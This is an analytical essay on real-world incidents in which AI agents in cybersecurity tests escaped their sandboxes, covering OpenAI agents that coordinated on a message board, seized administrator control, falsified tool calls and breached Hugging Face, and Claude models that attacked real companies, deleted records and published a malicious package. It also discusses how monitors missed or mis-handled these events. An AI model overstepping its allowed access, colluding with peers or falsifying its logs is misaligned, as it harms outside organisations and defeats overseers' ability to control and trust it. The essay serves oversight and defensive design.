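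Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes. People who rely on activity logs to review a team need to store those logs where the agents can't alter them.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report.

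On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. The rebuild erased the message board, whose significance the leaders of the response did not yet understand. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built another board.

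The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after another alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay of about a week as one of the main findings of OpenAI's report. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

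OpenAI says that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors afterwards on an incident it already understood. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, objects that detecting a problem in one record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless records, it would raise 1,000 false alarms per million.

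The June 27 alarm was accurate but did not lead to action. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This seems at least as important as better detection, because staff no longer need to prove that a run is dangerous before they stop it.

### A limit that existed only in the instructions

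OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and a fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

An outside partner had built all four tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the agents connected to the real internet. The prompts also did not specify which systems the agents could attack. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

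The results varied by model, as Anthropic explains in a later assessment:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack.
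- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Each run involved only one agent, so teamwork did not cause these failures. Anthropic initially described them as closer to operational errors than to misbehaviour by the models. It later concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed its actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Still, Anthropic believes effective isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

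The company then tested which of its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to rely more on reading its models' reasoning.

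A similar problem occurred without any configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during cybersecurity tests. The agent took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

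Writing "no network access" in the bug-fixing team's prompt is not enough. Before any agent starts, a short script in each sandbox could try to contact an outside website and the live customer database. If either attempt succeeds, the harness should cancel the run.

### Does safety carry over from one agent to a group?

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the safety of individual agents often doesn't carry over to the group. A group can lack a safety property that each member has, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. Anderson also argues that failures may be correlated, so when one agent starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. This could make large groups dangerous even if no agent has a lasting harmful goal.

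The Hugging Face attack gives the argument some support. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

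Anderson acknowledges that the agents who joined may have been unusually easy to persuade, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those who joined were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how readily a typical agent would join an attack.

The agents could also have behaved similarly without persuading one another. Most ran on the same model and faced tasks that seemed impossible, so they might have made the same choices independently. In laboratory tests by Anthropic, identical agents often made the same choice, although communication may have contributed there too. Anderson allows that misbehaviour could spread between agents or arise from something in their shared surroundings.

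The choice of limits depends on whether the main problem is persuasion or a shared cause. For persuasion, developers should restrict contact between agents and train them to reject instructions from unauthorised peers. For a shared cause, they should remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping when they get stuck. OpenAI is working on both. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to reduce.

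OpenAI's report describes several agents that refused to take part in the attack and some that took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. Anderson, whose essay appeared the same day, wrote that there was no evidence yet of agents trying to stop the others. Refusals limited how many agents joined but did not stop the attack. A team needs a way for an objecting agent to alert a person, because the others can continue after it refuses.

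Anderson also claims that uncontrolled groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals, because agents with large goals have more reason to recruit others. This claim has weaker support. Anderson calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed, since that group stayed focused on passing its tests.

### What case reports leave open

Comparing the Fermat run with the Hugging Face attack doesn't show that the limits caused the difference, because neither case has a comparison group. Nobody ran the 1,000 mathematician agents without their sandboxes, or gave the same ExploitGym agents full monitoring during the July tests. The two groups also used different models, and the Fermat agents had to prove a theorem, while the ExploitGym agents had to break into software and often had no legitimate way to succeed.

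OpenAI's later tests come closer to a controlled comparison. On ExploitGym, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This is good evidence that a model's setup affects its behavior. But OpenAI built the test after the incident, and because it changed the harness and prompt together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

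The companies also decided what to publish. Anthropic wrote the account of its own successful Fermat run. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, agreed on its seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details from their report. The researchers say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, even though some of the attackers had run on that model. The researchers found errors in these agents' work and expect to have missed others.

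Published incidents can't show how often such failures happen, because uneventful runs rarely get a report. Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to reach the second stage of the search, and agents in the rest probably had little opportunity to attack an outside system. The UK institute did measure a rate, 9 in 43, but for one model doing hacking exercises with its safeguards off, so it is a poor guide to a team that fixes bugs.
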